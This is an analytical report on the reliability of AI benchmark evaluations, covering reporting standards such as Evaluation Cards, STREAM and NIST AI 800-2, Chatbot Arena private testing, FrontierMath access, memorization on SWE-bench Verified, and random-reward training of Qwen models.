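HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) and Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, are harnesses that standardise how people run tests, but two testers who use the same harness with the same settings can still get different results. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the marks with Stanford's, question by question. On one benchmark, the two runs used different questions despite having the same settings, because the order of the source data had changed. On another, Pythia returned empty answers in Stanford's run and scored zero, but gave real answers in the rerun and scored slightly above zero. On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the marks agreed, which is consistent with the ordinary randomness in a model's answers.

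Batzner and colleagues could make this comparison because their project, Every Eval Ever, converts evaluation results into a single format. HELM, Inspect and the EleutherAI harness save their output in incompatible formats, and the project's database draws on 31 in all. The common format records who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, the scores and, where possible, every question and answer. When two results conflict, the database keeps both.

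The format also captures differences in how metrics with the same name are calculated. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower values are better. It equals e^(L/N), where L is the model's total prediction error and N is the length of the text. Some programs count the length in tokens and others in words, so Llama-2-7B gets 5.47 or 8.79 for the same predictions.

Evaluation Cards takes its test results from this database, so it has the same gaps. Batzner and colleagues weighted the 31 formats equally and found that 23% of records included a temperature. The share was about 6% in the Evaluation Cards audit, which weighted each combination of model, benchmark and metric equally. A few very large sources that omit the temperature would explain most of the difference.

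STREAM is a standard for how companies report tests of dangerous abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it in consultation with 23 experts, and the first version, published in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, covers benchmarks related to chemical and biological weapons. Its 28 criteria cover the threat, how the test was built and marked, how testers got the best performance from the model, the results, the comparison with people, and the interpretation. STREAM requires more detail than Evaluation Cards about how a company reached its conclusion. The company should state which results would show that the model has a dangerous ability, what evidence would overturn its judgement, and how long its staff had to interpret the results before release. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the company can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement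 from that body.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied these criteria to company reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before STREAM. Some criteria are alternatives, which left 23 to compare. Each of 16 criteria was fully or partly met by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included a full description of how the testers prompted the model and a statement of what would falsify the conclusion.

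One of their examples shows why a change to a test needs an explanation. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test where each question had one correct option. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran a harder version in which the model had to select every correct option, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The single-answer version may have been too easy to separate the two models. OpenAI did state which version it had used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the report came out, but a reader of the report would have missed the improvement from o1 to o3.

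STREAM does not cover experiments in which researchers give some people access to a model and compare their performance with that of people without it. For these, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes 33 guidelines.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance on benchmarking, NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It covers three steps: defining the objective and selecting a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the institute released the initial public draft on January 30, 2026 and accepted comments until March 31. NIST does not appear to have released a final version. Researchers at Princeton University submitted findings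 on the reliability of AI agents in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

A related publication, NIST AI 800-3, deals with the random variation that the 5% threshold does not account for. NIST used results from 22 models on three benchmarks to show that a more detailed statistical model can often measure the uncertainty in a score more precisely than current methods.

Governments are also trying to agree on practices internationally. NIST (2026) reported that a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations emerged from a December 2025 meeting in San Diego between a network of government AI institutes, companies and technical organisations. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), the international network, followed in July. It is narrow in scope, excluding the design of new tests, the interpretation of results, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and tests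 of agents, for which it refers readers to the NIST draft and other guides. Most of these standards cover the test and the report, and barely address whether the testers are independent.

### The risk of entrenching a poor test

A common standard could do harm if it makes a bad benchmark look authoritative. A score with a complete record and a place in a public database is easier to quote, and companies may then train their models to raise it. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues criticised benchmarks presented as measures of "general" abilities, such as understanding language or images. They compared them to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to display everything in the world, but whose rooms hold arbitrary categories and whose door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. A benchmark is likewise a finite collection that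 particular people assembled for particular purposes. A high score on GLUE, a set of language tasks, therefore cannot establish that a model understands language in general, even if the report records the temperature and the prompt.

Benchmarks have enough influence for this to matter. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, opens with two examples. In 1987, a speech benchmark from the US defence research agency DARPA showed that the best AI could not beat simple statistical methods, which contributed to a long decline in funding. In 2012, a neural network's success on the image benchmark ImageNet started the deep learning boom. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress despite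 their flaws. Raji and colleagues do not deny that benchmarks are useful, but object mainly to the broad claims people base on them.

Reporting rules need not dictate which test anyone uses. Evaluation Cards accepts results from any benchmark, even if the record is incomplete. Its fields include the benchmark's goal, the ability it is meant to measure, its intended uses and known limitations. A critic needs this information to show that a claim is too broad. STREAM likewise assesses the report and leaves the choice of test to the company. This argument is less convincing for HELM, whose leaderboards come with a chosen set of benchmarks, and it wouldn't apply to a rule that required every developer to use the same test.

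However, reporting rules can build in bias. When the coalition decided which 28 fields matter, it relied on literature that gives too much weight to English-language tests and the most advanced models. Reuel and colleagues call this risk "normative entrenchment" and accept that their open process for changing the fields lets people challenge such choices but does not remove the bias. A database can also direct attention to particular models and benchmarks without imposing any rule. In Every Eval Ever, five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems, and a researcher who wants scores to compare has a good reason to choose a benchmark that already has many. The objection seems stronger against making a particular test compulsory than against recording the details of tests, since leaving those details out would make poor benchmarks harder to expose.

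### Why adoption is a coordination problem

A common format is most useful when nearly everyone uses it, so the first companies to adopt it have to collect and publish their settings before they see much benefit. Readers still can't compare their results with competitors' scores. Suppose Heron scored 82% under its developer's own setup but would score 78% under a common one. If the developer publishes only the 78% and a competitor advertises 81% from its own setup, Heron will appear to be the weaker model. If both companies use the common setup, customers can compare the models properly and neither company is at a disadvantage for being careful. Batzner and colleagues describe evaluation infrastructure as a public good, which everybody needs but nobody has enough reason to build alone.

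The number of competing standards makes agreement harder. A tester gains little by following one standard if readers and leaderboards use another. Reuel and colleagues compare their system with 15 other documentation and infrastructure projects. One of them, *EvalCards*, has almost the same name and also proposes a standard card for disclosing evaluations.

The coalition responds by building on existing projects and making the system useful before everyone has agreed to it. Converters turn testers' existing logs into the common format, and the cards show missing fields alongside completed ones. Companies also benefit from taking part. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *How to use Evaluation Cards*, organisations that submit data through their own Hugging Face accounts can receive a verified mark. Contributors can also display their scores on a model's Hugging Face page, where the EvalEval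 Coalition explains that a badge links to the full record.

Agreeing on a format is probably easier than getting companies to disclose details. Once most people use one format, nobody gains much by choosing another, but a company with an unusually favourable setup gains by hiding it even when all its competitors publish theirs. Showing on a website that details are missing puts some pressure on the company, but only if customers look. Only one field, on whether developers still maintain a model or benchmark, depends entirely on them volunteering information, and it was empty throughout the audit. The system was new at the time, so this may change. But companies will probably disclose unflattering details only if someone with power over them insists, as NeurIPS did with authors when it required its reproducibility checklist.

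## Private testing and privileged access: Chatbot Arena and FrontierMath

A developer can have a hidden advantage over competitors taking the same test. It may try dozens of unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best score, or it may have access to benchmark questions and answers that its competitors have never seen. Even a complete record of the test settings would not reveal either advantage. In 2025, private testing led to a dispute over Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and undisclosed access to questions led to a dispute over FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

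### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any prompt and gets answers from two models, labelled only A and B. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site opened in April 2023 and had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. Its operators began as a research group called LMSYS and later became a company, LMArena, which now uses the name Arena.

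A simple win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank players in sports. Each model has a rating R, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Software finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. A model with a 20-point lead over another wins about 53% of the votes between them, and a model with a 100-point lead wins 64%. The method can use shared opponents to compare two models that have not met directly.

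Like a benchmark score, a rating has a standard error. If a model receives n votes against evenly matched opponents whose ratings are well established, its win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Near 50%, each rating point changes the chance of winning by about 0.00144. Dividing 0.5/√n by 0.00144 gives the rating a standard error of about 347/√n points, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000.

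### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported that an "experimental chat version" had a rating of 1417 on the Arena, near the top of the leaderboard. The public could not download that version.

LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. The Decoder (2025) reported that the model's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena also added the downloadable version to the site. By April 11 that version ranked 32nd, according to a user's post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

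Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that Chatbot Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had correctly labelled its entry "Experimental". The rating was accurate for the model voters saw, but a reader of the announcement could easily have mistaken it for the rating of the model Meta released.

### Private variants and unequal data

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that the site had wider problems. They combined records of about two million paired comparisons, or "battles", covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,800 battles from the site to look for unreleased models running under anonymous labels. They found 27 from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 (43 including the separate leaderboard for images), 10 from Google and none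 from academic laboratories. Developers did not have to publish the scores of these private variants.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they began the study because one of those models seemed to appear in too few battles. They therefore had an interest in the outcome, but LMArena did not dispute their count of Meta's variants in its reply. Private testing was also common by the operators' own account. Arena reported in May 2025 that it had evaluated over 400 public models and run over 300 pre-release tests.

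Taking part in battles also gives developers data. A company that serves its own model sees every prompt the site sends to it. If another firm hosts the model, the developer could request only 20% of the data from its battles. Singh and colleagues used shares of battles to estimate shares of data, and put OpenAI at 20.4% and Google at 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the critics had undercounted open models, whose true share it put at 40.9%. But Singh and colleagues' figures for open-weight and fully open models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the total but disagree about whether the split is fair. LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for visitors.

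To estimate how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, changing only the share of Arena data in the training mix. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o judging their answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate was 23.5% without Arena data, 42.7% with 30% Arena data, and 49.9% with 70%, a relative gain of 112% over the copy trained without it. Scores on MMLU fell slightly, so the Arena data did not seem to improve the model's general knowledge.

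LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test marked by an AI, with no human votes, and so cannot support a claim about the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the site's human rankings, but a correlation found across ordinary models may not hold for models trained on Arena prompts. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data helps with Arena-style questions, but it doesn't measure how many rating points a company would gain. Some gain on the live site is likely, because 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere received from the site in December 2024 came up again word for word in January.

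Singh and colleagues also found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, but the official list of retired models contained 47. Retirement can distort the ranking if visitors' questions change, because the retired model's old results still affect the ratings of its former opponents. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the order of the others. Since the researchers chose the win probabilities, the simulation shows only that such a distortion is possible.

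### Choosing the best of 27

Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model and measures each one's score with a standard error of 10 points, which takes about 1,200 votes per version. Each score has a 2.3% chance of being at least 20 points too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 scores is that much too high is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or 46%.

On average, the best of N readings exceeds the true value by the standard error multiplied by e_N, the mean of the largest of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 readings, e_N is about 2.0, so the best reading averages 20 points above the true value.

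| Versions tested | Average error of the best reading, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 |

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to the live Chatbot Arena. The copies were rated 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the error ranges overlapped and that the difference was statistical noise. It was right, since two identical models with standard errors of 11 points will differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer that can discard the lower rating benefits from this noise.

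The figure of 20 points assumes that the errors are normally distributed and independent. With over a thousand votes per version, they will be close to normally distributed. They are not fully independent, because all the versions face the same opponents, and a mistake in the opponents' ratings shifts every version's rating in the same direction. If the errors had a correlation of 0.2, the average excess would fall to about 18 points (20 × √0.8).

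The assumption that the versions are equally good is much less realistic. Suppose their true ratings also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest measured rating would then be about 28 points above the group's average, half from a real advantage and half from luck. The company would have found a version that voters do prefer, but it would advertise a rating about 14 points too high. Private testing can therefore help developers find their best models, as LMArena argues, and also inflate published scores, as critics complain.

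The calculation also assumes that the company chooses a variant by Arena rating alone. Meta has not published the ratings of its 27 variants, so outsiders cannot work out how much luck contributed to the 1417 rating.

The two sides' estimates of the effect differed widely. Singh and colleagues' paper reports simulated gains of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Gains that large require the readings to vary by 65 or 27 points, far more than voting error alone would produce, so they must come mainly from assumed differences in quality between variants. LMArena criticised the assumed spread as arbitrary and put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The method above gives 14. Luck in the voting therefore probably adds 10 to 20 points, which makes little difference to someone choosing a chatbot but can move a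 model several places where ratings are close.

### What the Arena changed

LMArena denied having a secret policy. It said that it had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. The Decoder reported that LMArena's team told critics that if such testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". LMArena still promised to mark retired models clearly and to label some scores as provisional. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it introduced this label on September 18, 2025, as a "preliminary" tag for any model it had tested anonymously before release. The tag stays until the model has enough fresh votes.

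Fresh votes reduce the error from selection if the company releases the same version it tested. If 1,200 private votes produced an excess of 20 points and the site adds 2,000 fresh votes, the excess falls to about 7.5 points (20 × 1,200/3,200). It would disappear if the site counted only the fresh votes. The operators can do this. On July 12, 2026, they recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* does not give a reason.

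As of October 2026, the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still let developers test several private variants, receive the results in confidence and withdraw a variant before the test ends. Arena still shares conversations from these tests with the developers. The rules set no fixed limit on the number of variants and do not require that number or the scores to be published. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be published permanently and for a limit of, for example, three variants at a time.

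Arena is stricter about which model it tests. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Once a test of a public model begins, nobody can stop it or withhold the score. The April version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let developers choose a system prompt (general instructions that come before the visitor's question), but the October version no longer mentions this option.

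### Who had the FrontierMath problems

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of new, unpublished problems that would take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved over 25% of them; no other model had solved more than 2%. On the same day, Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support in a new version of the FrontierMath paper. The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong that drew attention to the arrangement in January 2025. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's support.

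Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and the solutions, except for a 50-problem holdout set for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch AI had also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote on LessWrong that the organisation should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors about the sponsorship.

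Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. OpenAI has denied using the problems to guide o3's development. Outsiders could not check either statement. Commenters on the post pointed out that a developer can benefit from a test without training on it. A developer that scores many experimental versions on the same problems and continues with the best selects partly for luck on those problems, as a developer might on the Arena.

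A holdout set can expose this kind of advantage, because a model tuned to the familiar problems should do worse on the held-out ones. FrontierMath's holdout set was unfinished when OpenAI announced its score. The Decoder reported that Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's report was accurate but wrote that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set. Even the finished set, with 50 problems, can reveal only a large difference. At a true success rate of 25%, the score would have a standard error of about 6 points, so results anywhere from 13% to 37% would be unsurprising.

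On April 18, 2025, after OpenAI released o3 to the public, Epoch AI reported a score of about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had reported in December. The test set had 290 private problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. A 10% score on that many problems has a standard error of 1.8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold, allowed more computing power per problem or run a different selection of problems. A TechCrunch report reprinted by Business Ghana quotes OpenAI's Mark Chen as saying in December that the 25% came from "aggressive" computing settings. The report adds that OpenAI's December results included a lower figure close to Epoch AI's. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10*, reported that the model had also changed, since OpenAI said it had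 tuned the released o3 for speed.

These explanations are enough to account for the gap without any misuse of the problems. They don't rule misuse out, and OpenAI's access made the suspicion reasonable.

Keeping the problems private also meant that few people could look for mistakes in them. In June 2026, Epoch AI issued a new version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

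### Rules of conduct for a shared test

An evaluation standard would have to cover both how developers run a test and how they use it. Developers should report every variant they tested, ideally with its score. Even without scores, the number of variants would let readers estimate how much luck could have raised the best result. The operator of a public leaderboard already has these records and could make their publication a condition of taking part. If companies object that this reveals their plans, the operator could wait until the chosen model is public and list the other variants under anonymous labels. Retesting the chosen variant from scratch would remove the gain from luck, but not the advantage of tailoring a model to the site's voters. When a company tests its models in-house, outsiders have to rely on its word or on someone with access to its logs.

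A company that publishes a score should also name the exact model that produced it and say whether the public can use that model. If the public can't, the company should publish the score of the version that people can use. Meta could have done this the day it released Maverick. OpenAI could not have done this for o3 in December 2024 because the public version did not exist yet, but it could have said that the 25% came from a prototype using an unusually large amount of computing power.

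Finally, whoever publishes a benchmark should disclose who paid for it, who owns the problems, and which developers have seen the questions or solutions. Contributors need this information before they start work, and readers need it with the first score. A contract that forbids naming the sponsor would violate this rule. Even with disclosure, readers can't tell whether a developer used its access, so it is better to keep the problems from developers where possible.

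*AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes an AI system for research mathematicians, which Epoch AI tested on problems from FrontierMath's hardest tier. Epoch AI's staff entered the problems and collected the answers themselves, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work. The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), but it had no limit on tokens or on calls to the underlying model, so its score is not directly comparable with scores from Epoch AI's usual setup.

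## Undisclosed training data: SWE-bench Verified and the Qwen random-reward experiments

OpenAI got the FrontierMath problems through a contract, but developers can pick up most other benchmark questions by collecting training data from the web. If that data is secret, outsiders can't tell how much memorization contributed to a high score or to the apparent success of a new training method. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, partly because models had memorized some of the solutions. The problem with training methods became obvious in 2025, when one of Alibaba's Qwen models improved by 21 percentage points on a mathematics benchmark after training that rewarded its answers at random.

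### How memorized questions raise a score

Suppose a model has memorized a share c of a benchmark's tasks and always gets those right. On the other tasks, it succeeds at its true rate, p. Its measured score is then

s = c + (1 − c)p.

If a model can solve 60% of the tasks without memorization but has memorized 20% of them, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%. Rerunning the test would not reveal that memorization added eight points.

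The gain is c(1 − p), so it is larger for weaker models. With 20% of the tasks memorized, a model with a true rate of 30% scores 44%, while one with a true rate of 90% scores 92%. Memorization can make models look more alike than they are. It can also rank them in the wrong order, since the 60% model would score 68% and beat a model with a true rate of 65% that has memorized nothing.

An outsider who knows c can correct the score using p = (s − c)/(1 − c). If Heron had memorized 100 of its 500 chemistry questions, its 82% score would correspond to a true rate of 77.5%. If the outsider knows only that c is between 0 and 0.5, the true rate could be anywhere from 64% to 82%.

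The formula assumes that a model solves every task it saw during training and that those tasks are as difficult as the rest. Either assumption may be wrong. If seeing a task raises the chance of success only from 60% to 80%, the gain in the first example falls from eight points to four. If the model would have solved the memorized tasks anyway, memorizing them does not raise its score.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

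The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, used problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is a bug report or feature request that a programmer has since resolved. The model gets the report or request, along with the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see. Some tests check that the change solves the problem, and others check that it hasn't broken anything else. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, three per problem, and in 2024 released 500 that passed the review as SWE-bench Verified.

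OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%). That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 struggled with. The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500, but the 362 that OpenAI did not audit may also have flaws.

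The most common flaw was a test that required a detail missing from the problem description. In a problem from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions. A correct solution that gives the function another name fails. Other tests covered more than the description did. One problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests also check the fixes for two others.

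These flaws make memorization more valuable. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. A good programmer who had never seen the later version of Django would probably have failed the task.

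OpenAI then looked for memorized solutions more systematically. For every problem, it gave GPT-5 the description, the original fix and the tests, and had it prompt three other models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had 15 turns to elicit memorized information and could change its approach after each reply. Another model judged how much task-specific information each reply contained. A further check of the cases it rated as strong made sure that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much.

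All three models reproduced some of the material. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, produced details of the description and the fix, including the exact line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. The GPT-5.2 example is less convincing, because the model received a hint that the software shouldn't query a database when the username is missing, which suggests most of the fix. But GPT-5.2 also named the right function and added the same check for a missing password, which was not in the hint.

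OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks that each model had memorized, so readers can't use the formula to correct old scores. The examples do show that models from three companies, including OpenAI, had memorized some tasks. Developers would have found this hard to prevent because the fixes are part of the projects' public code, and a model can learn them there even if its developer has removed every copy of the benchmark from the training data.

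Later scores are also hard to interpret. *Automating AI Research* (2026), published in Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, gives Claude Mythos Preview a score of 93.9%. If this refers to the 500-problem set, the model failed only about 30 problems, so it passed at least 50 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers had found flawed. It may have guessed the missing details or memorized them, or the problems may have been easier than the engineers thought. Only someone with access to Anthropic's training data could tell how many of the fixes it contained.

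Import AI still treats the benchmark as "a reliable proxy" for coding ability, and points out that most people at the leading AI companies now program entirely through AI systems. That is a reasonable reading of the large rise in scores since 2023, which memorization alone is unlikely to explain, but a gap of a few points between two leading models could easily come from differences in what they have memorized.

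OpenAI recommends the public part of SWE-bench Pro instead. It found some memorization there too, but it was rarer and milder, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. OpenAI also wants more benchmarks like GDPval, for which professionals write new tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the answers. Such benchmarks cost more to produce and, like FrontierMath, are harder for outsiders to check for mistakes.

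### Measuring overlap with and without the training data

A developer can measure train-test overlap by searching its training data for the text of the test. The usual method is to search for n-grams, which are sequences of n words or tokens. For example, if n is eight and a question begins "A 2-litre flask holds 0.5 moles of nitrogen gas", the software checks whether the training data contains the first eight words, then the eight starting from the second word, and so on.

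The result depends heavily on choices that vary between developers, such as the value of n, how many matches count as overlap, and whether near matches count. A short run will match common phrases. Zhang and colleagues found a match between a public training dataset and the LSAT, the American law school admission test, but the matching text was only a stock opening, "Which one of the following could be". This suggests that the dataset contains similar questions, but not that it contains the answers. A longer run avoids such matches but misses edited questions. Neither would catch a translation or a paraphrase, such as a web page that calculates the pressure of half a mole of nitrogen in a two-litre container. The developer also has to search the data from every stage of training, and may not have complete records of it.

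Few developers publish even an imperfect figure for the overlap between their training data and test sets. Nine developers met the standard that Zhang and colleagues set in 2024. Four of them had released their training data, and the other five (OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Writer and Apple) had published an analysis of the overlap. The standard was low because it required meaningful information but did not assess the quality of the method. The Foundation Model Transparency Index later found that none of the companies it scored disclosed the overlap. Zhang and colleagues had also proposed that all developers use the same procedure, benchmarks and software. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but most developers had too little incentive to adopt the proposal.

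Outsiders without access to the training data can test for memorization by asking a model to complete a cut-off question. A correct completion is strong evidence if the ending is long and unpredictable. But a failure proves little, because seeing a question a few times may improve a model's performance without enabling it to recite the question. Other methods look for unusual words to which the model assigns a surprisingly high probability, but these also work only under certain conditions, such as when the text appeared often enough in training.

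Some benchmark makers include a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that developers can use to find and remove the benchmark from their training data. A model that can repeat the string was probably trained on the benchmark. However, people who copy the questions to other websites often leave the string out, and a model might have learned the string from a page that only discusses it.

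Benchmark makers can also keep adding new questions, but this is expensive and makes progress harder to track, because a change in the score may come from the new questions.

### Rewarding a model at random

The same uncertainty affects claims about training methods. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to improve a model's reasoning. The model writes several answers to a question, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if its final result is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes the answers with higher rewards more likely.

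The researchers kept the training questions and settings the same but replaced the correct reward with increasingly poor ones. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. Before this training it scored 49.4% on the MATH-500 benchmark.

| Reward | Which answers received it | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Those with the right result | 29.1 |
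| Majority vote | Those that matched the model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | Those that matched a particular wrong result | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all answers, by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put a result in the required box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned at random produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The share of answers rewarded made little difference to the final result. Even rewarding one answer in a thousand eventually produced a gain, though rewarding none had no effect.

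Other model families behaved differently. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with correct rewards. Meta's Llama 3 models gained little from random or incorrect rewards, and some got worse.

Many researchers had tested their new training methods only or mainly on Qwen models. Shao and colleagues tried two of these methods on a wider range of models. Both worked well on Qwen, but with few exceptions they did not improve the others. Someone who had tested a new reward only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and seen a gain of 20 points might therefore have found a reward no better than a random one. To support a claim about a new method, researchers would need to compare the resulting model with one given the same training with a random reward, as well as with the original model before this training.

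### A habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues suggested that the training had strengthened a useful behavior from pre-training, which was reasoning in Python code. Before the training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of its answers without code. After training with random rewards, more than 95% of its answers contained code.

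They also changed the habit directly. When they made the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. But the habit cannot be the whole explanation. When they stopped rewarding answers that contained Python, the format reward no longer helped, but the incorrect reward still raised the MATH-500 score as much as before.

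The proposed explanation for how random rewards could strengthen a habit is clipping, a feature of the training algorithm that limits how much a token's probability can change in one round, for example to 20% in either direction. Without clipping, random rewards should raise and lower the probability of each kind of answer equally often. With clipping, once a token's probability passes the upper limit, rewards that would raise it further have no effect, but those that would lower it still do. Below the lower limit, only rewards that would raise the probability have an effect.

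For a token that starts with a probability of 85%, the upper limit is 102%, which it can never reach, so only the lower limit has any effect, and it pushes the probability back up. A token that starts at 50% has limits of 40% and 60%, so it can be pushed either way. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model was already very likely to write. When the researchers turned clipping off, runs no longer improved reliably and instead got better or worse by chance.

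### Whether Qwen had seen the questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen was already likely to write the answers to the test. They gave models the first 60% of each question and checked whether the models could complete the rest exactly.

| Benchmark | Number of questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
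| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% |

In one example, the related model Qwen2.5-7B received the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It supplied the rest of the question, "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", and gave the correct answer, 7. Many continuations would have made sense, so the model is very unlikely to have guessed this one. Completion fell to zero on the two benchmarks newer than the model, so the results are hard to attribute to skill at predicting mathematical questions.

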